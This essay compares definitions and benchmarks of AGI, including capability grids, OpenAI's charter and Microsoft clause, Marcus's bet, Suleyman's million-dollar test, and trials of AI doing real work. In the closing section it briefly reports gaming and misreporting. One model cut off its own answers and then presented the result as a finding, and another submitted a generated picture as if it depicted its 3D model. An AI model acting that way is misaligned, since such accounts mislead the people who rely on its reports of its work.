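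They also leave open whether some tasks, such as the metacognitive ones, should be compulsory. If the last two tasks in the example were compulsory, the system would stay at Emerging whatever share of tasks was required. The choice of tasks matters just as much. If the tester replaced the contract and the program with two more tests of lasting learning, and the system did badly on both, it would reach Expert on only four tasks and Competent on six. It would then be Competent under a simple-majority rule.

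Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to the grid's other axis, generality. They argue that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting a system's impact requires knowing more than whether it is narrow or general. They propose six grades, from G.0 for a system that can do nothing to G.5 for one that can do every human cognitive task. A program that plays only Go is at G.1, and one that has mastered board games as a group is at G.2. A G.3 system covers several domains, and a G.4 system covers most of them.

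The objection is fair. Morris and colleagues themselves define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and a range can be wider or narrower. But the six grades include no standard for how good "mastery" or "successful" operation has to be, so they lack the comparison with people that makes the levels useful.

A tester could keep both by reporting the share of tasks passed at each standard. For the invented system, that would be 100% at Emerging, 80% at Competent, 60% at Expert and 10% at Virtuoso. Such a profile would also describe what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls "savant" AI, which is superhuman at some things and far below people at others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses her objection to the common assumption that AI advances in a line from narrow to general to superintelligent.

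### Two attempts to specify the tasks

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". Marcus is one of the co-authors. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which mental test scores rise and fall together. They adapted human tests for ten broad abilities, excluding physical skills, and gave each a weight of 10%. A system needs the full 100% to count as AGI. They scored two models:

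| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

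GPT-5's full marks in mathematics, which includes arithmetic, show how quickly Marcus's examples from 2023 went out of date. Mathematics counts for at most 10% of the total, so excelling at it can't make up for a poor memory. But the total can still mislead, because a system could score 90% while unable to retain anything it learned, and Shanahan might not consider that system 90% of the way to AGI.

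*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also names ten faculties, but not the same ten. It includes attention, metacognition and social cognition, and treats speed separately because speed depends partly on hardware. Listing faculties is something of a reversal for Legg, who had written in his thesis that specifying the capacities intelligence needs was very difficult and would depend on the tasks.

Testers first give a system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, ideally kept private so that the system can't have seen the answers. They give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Then they plot where the system falls among those people on each faculty. The paper's only profiles so far are of three hypothetical systems. It reports large gaps in the available tests for metacognition and learning, the two abilities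 that Principle 3 requires.

This procedure changes the comparison group from adults skilled at the task, used in 2023, to educated adults in general. The new standard may still be higher than it appears. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* treats a system above the median on all ten faculties as equal to at least half the sample. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the true share would be higher, but still well under half.

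Neither project re-rates current models on the scale from "Levels of AGI", and two other works repeat the 2023 rating without new tests. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply it to systems of "circa 2024", and *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) cites it unchanged. The rating is clearly out of date for mathematics, which Morris and colleagues gave as an example of an Emerging skill. To produce a new overall rating, researchers would need to agree on a list of tasks and compare models with skilled adults on each. Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare models with a well-educated adult, and Google DeepMind's new procedure compares them with a cross-section of the public.

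## Definitions by results in the world: OpenAI, Marcus and Suleyman

The definitions from OpenAI, Marcus and Suleyman (case studies 6, 7 and 8) start from things people want done, such as paid work, a cooked meal or a profitable business, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues and Google DeepMind's own researchers built their tests from lists of mental abilities. One question about these three definitions is whether an AGI must do these things in the world or only be able to. Under Principle 4, the ability is enough. Under Principle 5, tests should resemble real tasks. The two principles are hard to satisfy together because the most realistic test of a system is to put it to work.

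### OpenAI: economically valuable work

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues approve of this definition because it leaves open how the systems work and offers economic value as a possible yardstick. But they point out that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear economic value. They add that somebody has to deploy a system before it can produce economic value, and that the law or public opinion may prevent deployment.

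The objection about price is fair but minor. As Morris and colleagues admit, creativity earns money through books and films, and emotional intelligence may help people run companies. A bigger problem is that prices change. If machines translated documents for almost nothing, translation would become a smaller part of economically valuable work, and a system would get less credit for doing it well. The work that kept its value would tend to be work that machines could not yet do.

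The objection about deployment is weak, because "outperform" can describe an ability. If one job applicant does a trial task better than another, she has outperformed the other before anyone hires her. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had also publicly defined AGI as a system "capable of" performing most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. If that paraphrase is accurate, this definition answers the objection. It also excludes manual work. Morris and colleagues had to infer that exclusion from OpenAI's decision to close its robotics division in 2021.

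OpenAI has since shown that a model can be tested on economically valuable work without being deployed. Its 2025 benchmark, GDPval, consists of tasks from paid occupations, and experts compare each model's work with a professional's. According to Towards AI's *TAI #183*, GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of these comparisons, up from 38.8% for GPT-5.

Morris and colleagues do not discuss the phrase "highly autonomous" in their case study, although it marks the clearest difference between OpenAI's charter and their own scale. They rate autonomy separately from capability because people may build an AGI and choose to keep it under close control. A system that did excellent legal work but needed a lawyer to direct every step could score well on their scale and still fail OpenAI's definition. The two approaches are compatible if "highly autonomous" means that a system could work alone, whether or not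 anyone lets it, because that ability would then be one more capability to test.

### The contract that depended on AGI

For several years, a great deal of money depended on what counted as AGI. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. At first OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, and Fortune reports that Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

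The charter's definition was too vague for this purpose. Willison cites a December 2024 report in The Information, a technology publication, about an undisclosed agreement from the previous year. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition also concerned an ability, but it is hard to see how OpenAI could have demonstrated that ability without selling something. Nor did the definition require generality, since a narrow system that designed very successful drugs might have met it.

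OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025 that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would continue to receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, whether or not the panel had verified AGI.

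The panel was part of the deal for six months. Under terms Microsoft (2026) announced in April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) puts Microsoft's income from its OpenAI agreements at about $10 billion in one quarter. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Latent Space reported that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had said AGI was here, but by then the payments and the licence no longer depended on whether AGI had been achieved.

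### Marcus: five tasks and a bet

At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that he was wrong. Marcus defined AGI for the bet as a flexible and general intelligence at least roughly as resourceful and reliable as a human's. With Ernest Davis, he also drew up five tasks that he predicted AI would be unable to do in 2029.

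One of Marcus's tasks was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. He based it on Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, in which a machine must make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar house. Morris and colleagues named their case study after the Coffee Test, although cooking competently is much harder than making coffee.

"Levels of AGI" praises Marcus's definition for covering both generality and performance, and takes "flexible" to imply that the system can learn. Legg, a co-author, had told Marcus in 2022 that he was happy with the definition. The paper also welcomes the attempt to attach a test to a definition, but it doubts that passing all five tasks would necessarily make a system an AGI, and it notes that the cooking task requires a robot.

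"Levels of AGI" leaves out the scoring rule for Marcus's bet. Under the original letter, Marcus would lose if AI managed at least three of the five tasks in 2029, since he thought that one or two would not show generality. In June 2024, after the first version of the paper, he clarified that a single system had to do all three.

Requiring only three of the five tasks largely answers the complaint about robots, because a system could win without doing the kitchen task. But it strengthens the doubt about whether the tasks are sufficient, since three tasks are a smaller sample than five. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, wrote that AI would have to clear at least three tasks before anyone could really say that AGI had been achieved. This makes three the minimum but leaves open whether three is enough. By then other backers had raised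 the stake to $500,000, but Musk had not replied.

With about two years to go before 2029, the five tasks stand roughly as follows:

| Task | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Watch a film and explain its characters, conflicts and motivations | Unclear |
| Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably |
| Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen | No |
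| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language | Close, but not shown |
| Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Very nearly |

The evidence is strongest for mathematics. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, reports that a new Anthropic model built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. One theorem doesn't show that the model can handle "arbitrary proofs", but the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is so long and difficult that most others should be easier.

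For code, the closest test is MirrorCode, introduced in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, developed it with the evaluation organization METR. Models have to rebuild 25 real programs without seeing the source code or getting human help. A finished program shows exactly what the new one should do, whereas Marcus's user can only describe it. Latent Space, which tried GPT-6 Astra before its release, called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Few human engineers could write 10,000 lines without a bug, so Marcus's coding task sets a higher standard than his definition, which requires only reliability comparable to a human's.

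The verdicts on novels and films are less certain. GPT-5 did much better at reading than at vision in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, but those tests did not use whole novels or films. No robot is publicly known to have cooked competently across a range of unfamiliar kitchens. A single model may therefore need to pass only the film or code task to reach three, and whether it has already done so depends on how strictly a judge interprets "accurately" and "bug-free".

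### Suleyman: a million dollars

Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, proposed the Modern Turing Test, which tests what AI can achieve in the world. Someone gives a system $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The system has to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. People may approve some decisions, open a bank account and sign documents, but the AI has to do the work. Suleyman called systems that could pass the test artificial capable intelligence (ACI), and thought something like ACI might be only two years away.

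Suleyman did not offer ACI or its test as a definition of AGI. He placed ACI between the AI of 2023 and AGI, expected it "long before we get to an AGI", and wrote that the test was not meant to find out whether a machine was intelligent "as such". Morris and colleagues allow for this by calling their nine examples definitions of AGI "or AGI-adjacent concepts", but they later list Suleyman's among "existing definitions of AGI" and match it to their Competent level. The million-dollar test also fits that level poorly, since the median online retailer does not multiply an investment by ten in a few months.

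Morris and colleagues reasonably object that the test is narrower than OpenAI's definition and that a system told only to make money might do so in harmful ways. Suleyman's later wording partly answers the second objection. Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, quotes him asking in January whether an agent could "legally" turn $100,000 into $1 million. Adding "legally" rules out fraud, but an agent could still harm people by legal means. Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft's AI division, also described ACI as the next big milestone on the way to AGI.

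The best-documented trials of AI-run businesses have been far smaller. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, run a shop from a small fridge in its San Francisco office. According to *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026), Claudius could search the web, order stock by messaging a partner company and talk to customers on the office chat system. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their value, and Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius".

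A second phase went better. Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius software for tracking customers and stock, and added a second AI agent as its chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, people could still manipulate the system, and it still ran into legal problems. A summary of Anthropic's report, *Project Vend*, gives one progress figure of $2,649 towards a quarterly target of $15,000. Many of the customers were Anthropic's own staff. These results fall far short of a million dollars, though they come from 2025 models and are a poor guide to what the best models could do now.

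Even a system that made the million might have done so by luck. Suppose 100 agents with no business skill each stake their $100,000 on a fair bet with a one-in-ten chance of paying $1 million. On average they end with the $100,000 they started with, but about ten pass the test and the rest lose everything. Without borrowing money, an agent can't raise its chance above one in ten through any series of fair bets. An agent could take a similar gamble in retail by spending its whole budget on one fashionable product.

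Repeating the test would help, because an agent that relied on these bets would pass at least five of ten independent runs only about once in 600 attempts. Five passes would therefore be good evidence of skill. But ten runs would take several months and $1 million in capital, and the agent would be trading with real people throughout.

### Realistic tests without release

Principle 4 is meant to keep definitions of AGI from requiring deployment. Morris and colleagues contrast a definition under which AI must already have replaced a certain share of workers with one under which it must be capable of replacing them. Laws, public attitudes and safety concerns can all keep a system out of use without changing what it can do. This argument is convincing, but they drew it from OpenAI's charter, where it barely applies. Suleyman's test would have been a much better example because it requires live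 trading. Suleyman himself raised the safety concern, writing that there should be a discussion, and probably a pause, before anyone let such a system loose. Morris and colleagues do not mention deployment in their review of his test.

"Levels of AGI" praises Suleyman's test for its realism. Principle 5 calls for tests based on tasks that people value for any reason, including social and artistic reasons, even if such tests are hard to score automatically. Suleyman's test is realistic largely because it involves real suppliers, who can miss deadlines, and real customers, who can change their minds. Under Principle 4, however, a definition of AGI should not require this kind of real-world deployment.

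"Levels of AGI" has a similar conflict in its discussion of DALL-E 2, an early image generator. The paper rates DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but says it may be only Competent in practice because most users struggle to write good prompts. The paper concludes that benchmarks should approximate "deployed rather than idealized performance". A demonstration by a skilled user would be enough for the higher rating under Principle 4, but Principle 5 calls for testing with ordinary users, which might lower the rating.

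The best way to reconcile the principles is to test a system under realistic conditions before releasing it. Principle 4 concerns what a system must have done to count as AGI, and Principle 5 concerns which evidence to trust. Learner drivers take a test on ordinary roads before they may drive alone. Testers can likewise give an AI system real work, including missing information and awkward files, and have the people who usually judge such work assess the result before anyone relies on it. Morris and colleagues propose something close to this for dangerous abilities, which they would test in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

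For example, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they apply to employees, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand the task over. In October the two leading models, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so severely that 22% of runs returned none, then reported this as a discovery about the models. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

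*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test in November with six models, including newer versions of both leaders. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. The result supports the doubt about Marcus's tasks, since a model that can formalize a famous proof may still be unable to do ordinary office work to a professional standard. The test covers only one employer, whose work is mostly research, but it required no deployment and had practical consequences. Hong and colleagues had already dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

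Judging such work takes care. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, evaluators ask whether a client would accept what the AI delivers. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model and an attractive picture that was supposed to show the model but came from an image generator. The researchers built an automated judge to inspect the files as a client would, but concluded that they still needed human judges.

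Closed tests also miss some abilities. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that models did well on GDPval when they were given all the background. They seemed to do worse in occupations where people build connections over time or have to work out what a client really wants. Testers can imitate some of this by hiring people to play difficult customers, but they cannot easily reproduce a year of running a business in an afternoon. For abilities of that kind, a small supervised trial such as Anthropic's office shop may provide the only good evidence. Such a trial is strictly speaking a deployment, but the worst likely outcome is losing money on stock.
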